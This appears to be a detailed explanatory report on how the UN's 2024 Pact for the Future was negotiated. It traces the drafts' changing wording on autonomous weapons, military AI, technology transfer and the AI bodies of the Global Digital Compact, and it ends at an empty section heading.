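# Negotiating the UN Pact for the Future in 2024: the drafts, the technology and AI provisions, and the adoption vote

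## How the Pact was drafted, from the zero draft to the tabled text

The Pact for the Future is a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in which each of the organisation's 193 member states has one vote. It covers subjects including development finance, war, technology, young people and the reform of international institutions. Its two annexes are the Global Digital Compact, on digital cooperation and the governance of artificial intelligence, and the Declaration on Future Generations. The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes on 22 September 2024, at the opening of the Summit of the Future, a two-day meeting of leaders in New York. The United Nations' catalogue entry for *The Pact for the Future* (2024) lists it as resolution 79/1, adopted without a vote.

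Like almost every General Assembly resolution, the Pact is not legally binding on states. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can decide the organisation's own affairs, such as its budget, but it can only make recommendations to states. Treaties, by contrast, bind the states that ratify them, and Security Council decisions bind all UN members. Where the Pact repeats a duty that states already have under the Charter or the laws of war, they are bound by that earlier source. A resolution can still instruct the Secretary-General, set a review date, or provide agreed wording that governments can reuse in later negotiations.

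Egypt's delegate compared the first draft to "a letter of intent rather than a form of contract" and asked for more binding language, according to *2024 Summit of the Future* (2024), a fact sheet from Global Policy Watch, a project that monitors UN negotiations. Stronger verbs could make a promise more specific, and so harder to reinterpret later, though they could not have made the Pact legally binding.

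### From an anniversary declaration to five chapters

The United Nations' *About the Pact* traces the text to a declaration that states issued in 2020 for the organisation's seventy-fifth anniversary, and to Secretary-General António Guterres's follow-up report of September 2021, *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a Summit of the Future. In resolution 76/307, the General Assembly set the practical rules for the summit and decided that it would produce one concise, action-oriented document titled "A Pact for the Future".

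Agreeing on the document's scope took another year. On 30 August 2023, the General Assembly's President wrote to states that he would soon present a draft decision on scope (United Nations, 2023). The Assembly adopted it as decision 77/568, which set the headings of five chapters before anyone had drafted them. The chapters would cover, in order, sustainable development and its financing; peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; young people and future generations; and the reform of global governance. The outline placed weapons and other military uses of artificial intelligence in the second chapter and civilian uses in the third.

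### The two ambassadors who held the pen

Assembly presidents usually assign such negotiations to two ambassadors, one from a rich country and one from a developing country. For the Pact, these co-facilitators were Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia. They had already led the talks on scope, and in October 2023 the Assembly's President reappointed them to lead the negotiations on the text.

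States commented on the drafts and proposed changes, but the facilitators, Leendertse and Gertze, wrote the text and made many decisions along the way. With the first draft, they told delegations that they had been unable to include every issue states had raised. In May 2024 they informed delegations that they would take no further written submissions, would discuss the chapters in the order 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, and would leave the opening section until the rest was clearer (Leendertse and Gertze, 2024, *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future*). They also stopped attaching the names of states to proposed wording, so that delegations would argue about substance. As a result, outsiders can seldom tell from the drafts which government asked for a given change after that point. The United Nations letter of 17 July 2024, which bears both facilitators' names, ruled out new issues and new Actions.

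Russia objected to this concentration of power. On the day of adoption, its delegate complained that the coordinators had "unilaterally decided" what went into the documents and in what form, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The complaint is fair about who did the writing, but less convincing as a claim that states had no part in the work, since the calendar for the third round of talks alone lists fifteen meeting days between 28 May and 27 June. The facilitators also worked within limits, because decision 77/568 fixed their headings and a text that needs consensus cannot stray far from what most governments will tolerate.

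Both ambassadors remained co-facilitators until the Summit. Gertze explained in the United Nations letter of 27 August 2024 that Thomas Zahneisen, Leendertse's deputy, would take her place in the talks from that day until she could resume her duties. Philemon Yang, the new President of the General Assembly, still named Leendertse as co-facilitator when he sent out the next draft on 13 September (Yang, 2024).

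### The zero draft and its reception

Drafting began with submissions from states, which discussed the Pact informally in December 2023 and had until the end of that month to send in what they wanted in it. According to the United Nations' *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future* (2024), the letter that Leendertse and Gertze sent with their first draft, delegations submitted more than 80 papers, totalling about 620 pages, on behalf of the vast majority of the membership. Civil society, universities and companies sent close to 500 more contributions, which ran to several thousand pages. The contributors listed in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Zero Draft* include Amnesty International, Microsoft and the Helen Woodward Animal Center.

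The co-facilitators condensed this into twenty pages. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 26 January, has 148 numbered paragraphs. The first eighteen form the chapeau, the UN's word for an opening section that sets out a text's purpose. Most paragraphs begin with a verb such as "reaffirm", "recognize" or "commit", and nothing in the formatting distinguishes new promises from restated ones.

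The zero draft had gaps on several subjects because they were being negotiated separately. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact, and Brian Wallace of Jamaica and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands led the talks on the Declaration on Future Generations. The body of the zero draft had only one sentence on each of these annexes, stating that it "is annexed", although neither text had been agreed. Rev.2, in July, bracketed the equivalent sentences and marked them "TBC". The Intergovernmental Negotiations, under Austria and Kuwait, were handling Security Council reform, so the Pact's co-facilitators inserted only a note that language would follow in June.

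The co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 29 January. The harshest criticism came from Pakistan, speaking for itself and sixteen other states, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Egypt. The group complained that the draft mentioned human rights and multilateralism in almost every section but seemed to treat poverty and hunger as an afterthought, and that it made no concrete proposals for reforming international finance. It said it would propose extensive amendments. Brazil shared the concern about poverty and was very disappointed that the draft contained only a placeholder for Security Council reform. Cuba opposed giving companies, think tanks and large NGOs a bigger role at the UN because most of them have their headquarters in the global North, while the European Union wanted them involved from start to finish.

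Other delegations worried that the draft lacked ambition. Mexico wanted a bolder, shorter Pact with timetables attached to its proposals. Cameroon's delegate called the draft "a pact of good intentions" and warned that habitually settling for minimal solutions would produce another very basic document. South Africa also wanted bolder action in places, but praised the facilitators for taking on contentious subjects. Leendertse told the meeting that some issues were highly disputed and that the text could still change. After hearing the reactions, Gertze conceded that the draft could do more on poverty, hunger and inequality, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2024), a think tank that reports on UN talks.

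### Readings and revisions

A "reading" is a pass through the text by all delegations together. At the first, from 6 to 9 February, delegations made general comments and then discussed each chapter. Speakers had three minutes, or five if they spoke for a group. Before the second reading, the facilitators circulated a compilation text listing the changes states wanted. Delegations then went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The facilitators had planned to finish this on 6 March, but it took until 3 April, according to the United Nations letter of 8 April 2024 to civil society groups. The readings were private, and outside organisations had separate consultations.

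The second reading led to a new format. Rev.1 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 14 May, has 52 numbered Actions. Each opens with a one-sentence promise in bold, followed by a short explanation and lettered decisions under the words "We agree to". On civilians in war, the zero draft has three paragraphs of recognition and commitment, while Rev.1 has Action 12, "We will protect all civilians in armed conflict", with six decisions below it. Leendertse and Gertze explained that ambassadors had broadly agreed in April on a strategic Pact fit for heads of state, and that the new layout was meant to remove duplication and emphasise action. They issued Rev.1 without a chapeau, as they planned to negotiate that part later.

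The number of paragraphs fell from 148 to 63, which overstates how much was cut. Rev.1 is twenty pages long, like the zero draft, but the five chapters now fill all twenty.

Rev.2 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 17 July, came after the third reading and runs to thirty pages. It restored the chapeau, which now listed all 58 Actions by title, and changed "We agree to" to "We decide to". Ending poverty and ending hunger now each had an Action, placed second and third. These Actions address the complaint that Pakistan's group and Brazil made in January. Gertze's concession makes it plausible that the complaint prompted them, but this is an inference, because the co-facilitators described their changes only as attempts to bridge differences. The zero draft had scheduled a follow-up review meeting for no later than the end of the Assembly's eightieth session, in September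 2026. Rev.2 moved it to the start of the eighty-third, in 2028, and raised it to the level of heads of state and government.

Ambassadors were due to discuss the chapeau on 29 July and experts the five chapters in the first days of August, with a finished text by early August, but the schedule slipped by about three weeks. In a letter dated 12 August, the co-chairs of the separate negotiation on the Security Council sent states what they called a final revised version (United Nations, 2024), and they passed their contribution to the co-facilitators on 23 August. Rev.3 appeared on 27 August with 60 Actions and, for the first time, wording on the Security Council, which Brazil had waited seven months to see.

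Rev.4 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 13 September, returned to 58 Actions, in 86 paragraphs. Its chapeau gives the number of Actions, whereas Rev.2 had listed every title there. The layout was stable by then, but the content under a heading could still shrink considerably. Under the May draft, states would have asked the Secretary-General to "convene and operationalize emergency platforms" in response to global shocks such as a pandemic. Under the July draft, they would have asked for protocols for convening the platforms. The corresponding Action in Rev.4 omits emergency platforms and contains only a request to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response.

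| Draft | Date (2024) | Size | Main change of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 26 January | 148 paragraphs, no Actions | Chapeau and five chapters of continuous paragraphs |
| Rev.1 | 14 May | 52 Actions, 63 paragraphs | Numbered Actions with lettered decisions; no chapeau |
| Rev.2 | 17 July | 58 Actions, 82 paragraphs | Chapeau restored, with a list of every Action |
| Rev.3 | 27 August | 60 Actions | Security Council wording replaces the placeholder |
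| Rev.4 | 13 September | 58 Actions, 86 paragraphs | Chapeau gives the number of Actions in place of the list |
| Tabled text (A/79/L.2) | 20 September | 56 Actions | Formal draft resolution with both annexes attached |

### Silence and tabling

Once facilitators think a text is close to agreement, they can place it under a silence procedure by circulating it with a deadline for objections. If no state objects in time, the text counts as agreed and can go to the Assembly. A state that objects "breaks silence", normally by naming the paragraphs it cannot accept, and the facilitators then have to decide whether to reopen them. The procedure avoids a vote and puts the burden on governments that dislike the draft, since they have to object in writing, often within days. Because the procedure is informal, a government that kept quiet can still speak against the text or try to amend it when the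 Assembly meets.

States had a week, until 1 p.m. on 3 September, to object to Rev.3 under the silence procedure. *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (IISD, 2024) reports that they broke silence. They then had from Friday 13 September to 5 p.m. the following Monday to object to Rev.4.

There was also a fifth revision. Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024), a newsletter from the same monitoring project, reports that Pakistan's group broke silence on Rev.5 over paragraphs 20, 78 and 80. Rev.5 must date from between 13 and 20 September. In Rev.4 the passages on sovereign debt and climate finance are paragraphs 80 and 82, so two earlier paragraphs had been dropped. Most Actions have one numbered paragraph, and *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact, and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), in the online catalogue Spiderhub, counts 56 Actions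 in the adopted text. The last two Actions to be cut were therefore probably dropped in Rev.5.

Tabling turns a negotiating paper into a formal proposal. On 20 September Yang (2024) sent all delegations the Pact with its two annexes and told them that he had submitted it for publication as A/79/L.2. He wrote that he had spent the previous days meeting states and believed the texts had the broadest support among them, but he did not say that every objection had been settled. The United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the document that followed, lists the President of the General Assembly as its only sponsor. From then on, the Assembly's rules of procedure allowed any member to propose an amendment from the floor, as Russia did two days later.

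## Autonomous weapons and military AI: from a ban by treaty to continued discussion

In the zero draft of January 2024, states would have promised to conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. In the text adopted in September, they promised to advance discussions on an instrument of unspecified legal form. The drafts also had a separate commitment on military AI, a wider subject that includes uses such as analysing intelligence, and this commitment weakened over the same months.

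| Draft | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft (paragraphs 88 and 89) | Conclude a binding instrument "without delay" | Develop new norms, rules and principles |
| Rev.1 (Actions 23b, 24d and 24e) | Conclude a binding instrument "by 2026" | Strengthen oversight and establish "robust mechanisms" |
| Rev.2 (Actions 28b and 29d) | "Advance with urgency discussions" to develop "an instrument" | "Identify and address the risks" |
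| Rev.3 | As in Rev.2, but "without prejudging its nature" | As in Rev.2 |
| Tabled text (Actions 27b and 27d) | Hold the discussions in a named expert group; no description of the weapon | "Continue to assess" the risks |

### How the promise of a treaty disappeared

The zero draft's phrase "without delay" set no deadline. Rev.1, issued in May, changed this to "by 2026", which was also Secretary-General Guterres's deadline. Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes his call for a treaty against weapons that "function without human control or oversight", and the zero draft uses similar words.

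Rev.1 would also have banned more than Guterres asked for. He wanted to ban weapons that both operate without human control and cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Rev.1 would have banned any weapon that selected targets and applied force "without human control", even if it could be used in compliance with that law. States would have regulated all other autonomous weapons to keep their use lawful. Rev.1 also left out the word "lethal", so its ban could have covered systems that destroy equipment or injure people without killing them.

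The proposed treaty was dropped from the text between 14 May and 17 July, the period of the third reading. In the United Nations' July version of Rev.2, states would only "advance with urgency discussions" to develop "an instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The draft called for urgency instead of setting a deadline, and it placed the talks in "the existing intergovernmental process", whereas Rev.1 had named no forum. A government could have met this commitment by sending a delegation to meetings. Rev.2 restored the word "lethal" and Guterres's second test, but the description now identified a risk that an instrument or "other possible measures" might address, rather than weapons that states would ban.

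Rev.3 added the phrase "without prejudging its nature". This changed little in substance, since "an instrument" already left the legal form open, but it made it harder to argue later that states had meant a treaty. The phrase came from the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. They discuss LAWS in a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, and in 2023 they instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The UN (2024) repeated those words in the group's agenda.

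The tabled text, in the version on the UN website, names this expert group as the forum. The phrase "the existing intergovernmental process" probably meant the same group, but a state could have argued that it included the General Assembly, which had adopted its own resolution on LAWS, 78/241, in December 2023. The choice of forum matters because the expert group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result there, while the Assembly can decide by vote.

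The other late change was to the description of the weapons. The tabled text omits the phrase about machines that act without human control and does not otherwise explain why these weapons cause concern. It instead includes a clause recognising that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including LAWS. The expert group had adopted this as a guiding principle in 2019. Both supporters of a treaty and governments that think existing law is enough can accept it.

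Most of the final passage therefore repeats what states had already agreed in Geneva. It goes further than the group's mandate in one respect, by aiming to develop an instrument rather than only elements of one. It is weaker on timing, because the Convention's parties had told the group to finish "preferably before the end of 2025" and the Pact sets no date.

The same Action uses "negotiations" on another subject, preventing an arms race in outer space. States would "launch negotiations" in Rev.1 and "advance discussions" in Rev.2, but the tabled text again refers to negotiations, this time as "appropriate international negotiations". The commitment on LAWS stayed at discussions, which suggests that the resistance to negotiations concerned these weapons in particular.

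States made the last changes between 27 August and 20 September, the period in which Rev.4 and Rev.5 appeared. Surasky (2024), in *Pact for the Future Rev.4*, found that the most heavily reworded passages in Rev.4, the draft of 13 September, were those on international financial institutions and the environment. This makes it slightly more likely that the final cuts to the weapons text came in Rev.5, but the evidence is weak because Rev.4 also changed the wording and number of Actions.

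### Military AI and state conduct in cyberspace

The zero draft proposed new norms, rules and principles for military AI, and outsiders could have checked whether states produced them. Rev.1 kept that idea. States would "establish robust mechanisms, such as norms, rules and principles" covering military AI from design to retirement. They would also strengthen transparency, accountability and oversight for data-driven technology that affects international security.

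Under Rev.2 and Rev.3, governments would "identify and address" the risks and find ways to harness the opportunities. "Address" still implies doing something about a risk, but it leaves each government to decide what. In the tabled text, they would "continue to assess" the risks, which implies that the work is already under way, so a government that changes nothing can say it has complied. The late drafting made one small improvement by describing the risks as "existing and potential", which acknowledges that some are already here.

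The headings changed in the same direction. In May, the heading of the Action on new technologies was to "address the risks posed by emerging domains and technologies". By July, it was to address "potential risks" and seize opportunities. In the tabled text, the opportunities come first, and the risks are those "posed by their misuse". That phrase fits cyberattacks and terrorism well enough but fits autonomous weapons badly, because critics of LAWS worry about a weapon that works as its makers intended in the hands of a regular army.

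Until Rev.3, a separate Action covered digital technologies and AI as threats to peace. The tabled text no longer has it, and its two surviving commitments, on military AI and on helping poorer countries to use digital technology safely, moved into the Action on new technologies. The rest of it dealt with how states behave in cyberspace, and had already lost ground in July:

- Under Rev.1, states would implement "agreed norms, rules and principles of responsible State behavior" online. Rev.2 kept this.
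- Rev.1 would have had them ensure that neither governments nor private hackers intentionally damaged critical infrastructure, the systems behind essential public services. Rev.2 covered only what a state does or knowingly supports, and only if it breaches that state's obligations under international law.
- Rev.1 also asked the Secretary-General for options for a "multilateral accountability mechanism" to support the norms. Rev.2 omitted this request.

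Neither the norms nor the protection of infrastructure reappears in the tabled text's Actions on maritime security, terrorism, crime, disarmament or new technologies. The maritime security Action no longer includes Rev.2's reference to critical infrastructure. The nearest surviving provision is on cybercrime, where states promise to cooperate against organised crime committed through computer systems and welcome a draft UN convention. Such a convention helps governments prosecute criminals rather than restraining governments themselves. The text retains a general sentence that international law, including the Charter, will guide how states respond to technological risks.

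The practical loss is limited because the norms were already agreed and remain in place as voluntary commitments. A UN expert group drew up eleven of them in 2015, including one on critical infrastructure that Rev.2 followed closely, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. States gave up the chance to have heads of government restate the norms, and the more ambitious idea of a body that might hold states accountable for breaking them.

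### Who resisted, and on what grounds

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, blames the weakening of the weapons text on "a tiny minority of states, including Russia, India, the UK, and the US" in its statement *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions on killer robots*. The drafts cannot confirm this because they do not name the states behind each change, and the coalition is a party to the dispute. But Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom all resisted binding rules in Geneva in 2026, which makes the coalition's account of those three credible.

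The four governments have defended their position for years in the Geneva talks. American and British delegates have argued that humanitarian law already governs every weapon, however autonomous, and that non-binding guidance on applying it would be more useful than a new treaty. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. India has called a binding instrument premature and opposed a second process outside the Convention. None of these positions would exempt the weapons from the law, and all four are consistent with the humanitarian law clause in the tabled text.

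There is a reasonable case for accepting weaker wording to keep these governments in the talks. A treaty binds only the states that join it. When the Convention's parties could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines and later cluster munitions, other governments concluded treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out several of the countries most able to build such weapons. Negotiating outside the Convention would not guarantee wide support even for softer rules. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, governments considered a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that 30 countries, including China, did not sign it, although it would have committed them to relatively little.

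Campaigners reply that consensus lets the most reluctant government control the result. The expert group met from 26 to 30 August 2024, while states in New York were deciding whether to object to Rev.3. Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group "couldn't be further away" from a meaningful outcome. Stop Killer Robots wanted negotiations in a forum open to all states, "where progress cannot be blocked". It welcomed the Pact's mention of autonomous weapons and its call for urgency, but regretted that the text did not identify the risks or reflect what the campaign described as majority support for a treaty.

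After the Assembly adopted the Pact, Guterres told the Summit that it committed states to steps to "govern the use of lethal autonomous weapons". This was a generous reading, since the text commits them only to discussions that might lead to such governance.

### What the General Assembly added

On 2 December 2024, ten weeks after the Pact, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Pact's passage on these weapons mentions only humanitarian law, while the resolution affirms that the UN Charter, human rights law and international criminal law also apply to them. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the wider list matters if, for example, police or border guards use such weapons outside one.

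The resolution also helped to open a second set of talks. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes in its 2026 yearbook that discussions on autonomous weapons have expanded from Geneva to New York. So the Pact's choice of forum did not keep the subject out of the Assembly, and it could not have, because one resolution does not prevent the Assembly from adopting another.

The Pact had a more direct successor on military AI. In late 2024, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee considered a draft resolution that cites the Pact and uses its phrases about the life cycle of the technology and consultation with "relevant stakeholders". The draft led to resolution 79/239, under which the Secretary-General asked governments for their views. The UN's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises the opportunities and challenges they described. States then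 met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss how to respond.

This roughly matches the Pact's commitment to "continue to assess." According to SIPRI's yearbook, many of these conversations remain exploratory, with states still settling terms and listing concerns instead of devising ways to address them. In an earlier paper, SIPRI (2025) also warned that governments might be missing an opportunity to align their talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. The Pact had covered both subjects in one Action, but with separate commitments.

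### The expert group and the 2026 deadline

In Geneva, the Dutch chair of the expert group had been building a "rolling text" since 2024, a working draft revised between sessions. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil told the September 2025 session on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members.

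The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a report that all its members accepted. The report contains a characterisation of LAWS, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. These provisions go beyond the Pact, and Russia and the United States agreed to them, which is the best evidence so far for working by consensus. But agreement required considerable concessions. Human Rights Watch reports that governments including those two insisted on changes that narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The final version also omits earlier references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable.

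The Convention's review conference, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, while diplomats were consulting on these proposals, 163 countries voted in New York for a new resolution on LAWS.

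That majority did not bind the talks in Geneva. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

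The conference reached a decision at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the 128 parties agreed the group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold considers this a failure, with no clear content or settled legal status. "Elaborate" is stronger than it sounds, because diplomats often use it for drafting treaties, and the Pact itself welcomes "the elaboration" of the cybercrime convention. The weak term is "an instrument", which is as open as it was in Rev.2 of the Pact.

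The group is to report in 2028, so states will miss the 2026 deadline that Guterres set and Rev.1 briefly included. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which had wanted rules, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Even if the group produces a full text by 2028, the Convention's parties would need consensus to adopt it as a binding protocol.

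## Science, technology and civilian AI: the chapter and the Global Digital Compact

The third chapter of the Pact covers civilian science and technology, and is mostly about how poorer countries can obtain equipment, research money and skilled people. Only one general paragraph deals with AI. States addressed the governance of civilian AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they negotiated through a separate series of drafts. The hardest disputes in the chapter were over patents and the terms on which companies share green technology.

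### How the chapter took shape

In the United Nations zero draft, the chapter has twelve paragraphs, 91 to 102. They cover subjects such as the use of science in policymaking, the gap between rich and poor countries, and women's access to technology. None mentions AI, although the chapter on peace and security does. Paragraph 102 is a one-line placeholder for the Compact, whose first draft came two months later.

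Rev.1 turned these paragraphs into seven Actions, numbered 25 to 31, and added human rights and traditional knowledge, which the chapter had not covered. Rev.2 also had seven Actions, but the tabled text has six, numbered 28 to 33, because the facilitators had removed the one on intellectual property. Rev.2's introduction to the chapter lists AI among the technologies that are "dramatically changing our world". States would realise the potential of these technologies and manage their risks through international cooperation. No decisions follow from this paragraph, and it reached the tabled text almost unchanged. The main addition was "engagement with relevant stakeholders", the UN's term for companies, researchers, campaign groups and others outside government.

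The split between the chapter and the Compact dates to 2021, when Guterres's report *Our Common Agenda* called for a digital compact that states would agree at the Summit. IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024) explains that states would annex it to the Pact only if they reached agreement. The split allowed a separate team to work through technical questions about data, the internet and AI, but if the Compact had failed, the Pact would have had almost nothing on governing civilian AI.

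### Patents and green technology

Suppose a company in a rich country holds the patent on a cheap battery for storing solar power, and a poorer country wants to manufacture it. If technology moves on "mutually agreed terms", the company can set its price or refuse. "Concessional and preferential terms" are better than market terms, such as a licence at a reduced fee. "Flexibilities" are exceptions in intellectual property law. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the poorer country's government can in some circumstances let a local factory make the battery without the company's consent, as long as the company receives adequate payment.

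In UN talks, developing countries usually ask for concessional terms and freedom to use the flexibilities. Most of them negotiate together as the Group of 77 (G77), which now has more than 130 members. The United States, the European Union and other governments whose companies own many patents usually reply that strong patent protection encourages invention and that companies should share technology voluntarily. Governments probably divided along the same lines over the Pact, though this is an inference.

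The zero draft had only one general sentence on intellectual property, calling for a "balanced and effective" framework. Rev.1 turned this into a compromise in Action 27, under which states would "protect and enforce" intellectual property rights and also "apply the flexibilities" in existing law so that developing countries could use new technology.

Rev.2 dropped the flexibilities from the heading and changed the decision below it so that states would uphold their existing agreements, including "the right of Member States to use the flexibilities". This was much weaker than Rev.1, which would have committed governments to using the flexibilities, because TRIPS already gives them the right to do so. Confirming that right could still have helped a government facing pressure from a trading partner over a licence.

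Rev.3 kept the Action under the narrower heading, and Rev.4 removed it. Surasky writes that it was removed because positions were too far apart for consensus, and that the facilitators left the issue to the Compact. The Compact hardly addressed it. Its July draft mentions intellectual property only among the legal protections for data and does not refer to flexibilities. Developing countries therefore lost the acknowledgement of their right to use exceptions, and patent-holding countries lost the promise of enforcement.

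The dispute over environmentally sound technology ended differently. The zero draft called for poorer countries to receive it sooner and on favourable terms, "including on concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed". States had already accepted this language in 2015 as part of the Sustainable Development Goals. Rev.1 made it a lettered decision in Action 26, under which states would have agreed to accelerate such transfers. Rev.2 kept the words but moved them to the introductory paragraph, where states only "reiterate the need" to do so.

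Rev.3 reduced the formula to "mutually agreed terms", which would have made the Pact weaker than what the same governments had accepted nine years earlier. In the letter accompanying Rev.3, Gertze wrote that the draft reflected many "bridging proposals" from delegations and further balanced the language. The cut may have come from one of these proposals, but the letter does not include that detail.

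Rev.4 restored the concessional and preferential terms, and they remain in the tabled text. Surasky calls this a victory for developing countries but notes that transfers still depend on mutual agreement. It is a small victory, because the company in the battery example could still refuse, and the sentence never returned to the list of decisions. The facilitators restored the terms in the same draft that removed the Action on intellectual property. This looks like a trade between the two camps, though neither the facilitators nor any state described it as one.

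Digital technology never received the same treatment. In the first draft of the Compact, some references to technology transfer had no conditions attached. *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024), from the digital policy service Digital Watch, notes that the May revision used "on mutually agreed terms" consistently. The July draft did the same and offered no concessional terms. United Nations University's *Securing Pact Future Course Corrects Planet and People* found the phrase ambiguous in a draft of the Pact. It also found strong commitments to build poorer countries' scientific capacity but few details on how or where to do it.

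Rev.1 called on developed countries to help developing ones with training, finance and joint research. From Rev.2 onwards, the drafts also called on "developing countries in a position to do so", which could include China or the Gulf states.

### Smaller changes to the chapter

Several other edits altered what states were endorsing:

- **The right to development.** Rev.2 added this right to the Action on science and human rights, but the United Nations tabled text omits it there. Developing countries use the right to support claims for international help, and the United States has long objected to it. The Pact still affirms it in the chapter on sustainable development.
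- **Indigenous consent.** Rev.3 included the principle of free, prior and informed consent, under which Indigenous peoples can accept or refuse measures that affect them. Rev.4 added "as appropriate", which Surasky thinks gives governments a way to avoid applying it.
- **The Scientific Advisory Board.** In the zero draft and Rev.1, states would "welcome" this board, which Guterres had set up to advise him. From Rev.2 they would only "take note" of it, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval.
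- **Non-discrimination.** Rev.1 called for an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory environment" for scientific cooperation. Rev.2 left out "non-discriminatory", a word that matters to countries facing export controls, such as China. The Compact's July draft kept it in a passage on the digital economy.

### AI in the drafts of the Compact

The zero draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 1 April, proposed two new bodies for AI. An International Scientific Panel would assess the technology's risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research. An annual dialogue on governance would bring together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The draft also called for the Secretary-General to set up a fund to help poorer countries obtain data, computing power and training. All three proposals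 changed over the next fifteen weeks.

| Compact draft | Scientific panel | Dialogue | Finance | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months, with early warnings | Annual, for experts from inside and outside government | Fund with a target of US$100 million | "Non-military" applies only to safety standards |
| Rev.1, 15 May | Also covers other emerging technologies; no interval for reports | Annual "contact group" of government experts | Fund starting with US$100 million | No limit in the AI passage |
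| Rev.2, 26 June | AI only; annual reports | Annual, for member states, with input from others | Fund with no amount | AI passage refers to the "non-military domain" |
| Rev.3, 11 July | AI only; no mention of reports | Governments and others; no interval | "Innovative financing options" | Whole Compact limited to the "non-military domain" |

The panel survived every revision, but its mandate became less specific. Rev.1 of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* would have had it help develop common definitions, ways of assessing AI and measures to reduce its risks. Rev.2 (2024) dropped these tasks and required balanced geographic representation on the panel. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) also found that states would now promote "scientific understanding" of AI rather than "scientific consensus". A panel that states its members' shared conclusions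 can put more pressure on governments than one that describes the evidence. But researchers disagree sharply about where AI is heading, so a duty to reach consensus might have produced very cautious reports.

Negotiators revised more than once who should take part in the dialogue. The zero draft proposed an expert meeting with government AI safety institutes, which only a few countries then had. Rev.1 proposed a contact group that would also have drawn on officials responsible for AI safety and governance. Rev.2 opened the dialogue to all member states, which gave poorer countries an equal place but made the meeting less technical. The UN's *GDC Rev 3* (2024) brought back companies, researchers and civil society as participants and dropped the requirement to meet annually.

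The aims behind these bodies also became more modest. Under Rev.2, governments would still support compatible "safety standards as well as risk management" for AI. Under Rev.3, they would share best practices and promote common understanding, while a separate paragraph asked standards organisations, which are largely outside government, to work on safety. The wording on the UN's own role in governing AI also weakened, from "central" in the zero draft to "vital" in Rev.1, "critical" in Rev.2 and "important" in Rev.3.

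Developing countries' clearest loss was funding. The proposed US$100 million depended on voluntary contributions and would have amounted to less than US$1 million for each G77 member. Even so, a target would have let outsiders judge whether donors had paid. Rev.2 requested a fund of unspecified size and a progress report within twelve months. Rev.3 only invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options for the General Assembly to consider.

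The limit to non-military AI, by contrast, went from a detail to a condition on the entire Compact. In Rev.3 it appears in paragraph 4, which defines the Compact's scope. A practical argument for the limit is that governments already discuss weapons in disarmament bodies and might have refused a scientific panel with access to military questions. But a military can use the same AI model as a company, so a panel confined to civilian uses can assess only part of the risk. The limit also left the Pact's weak commitment to "continue to assess" military AI as the package's main provision on that subject.

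### Silence broken twice

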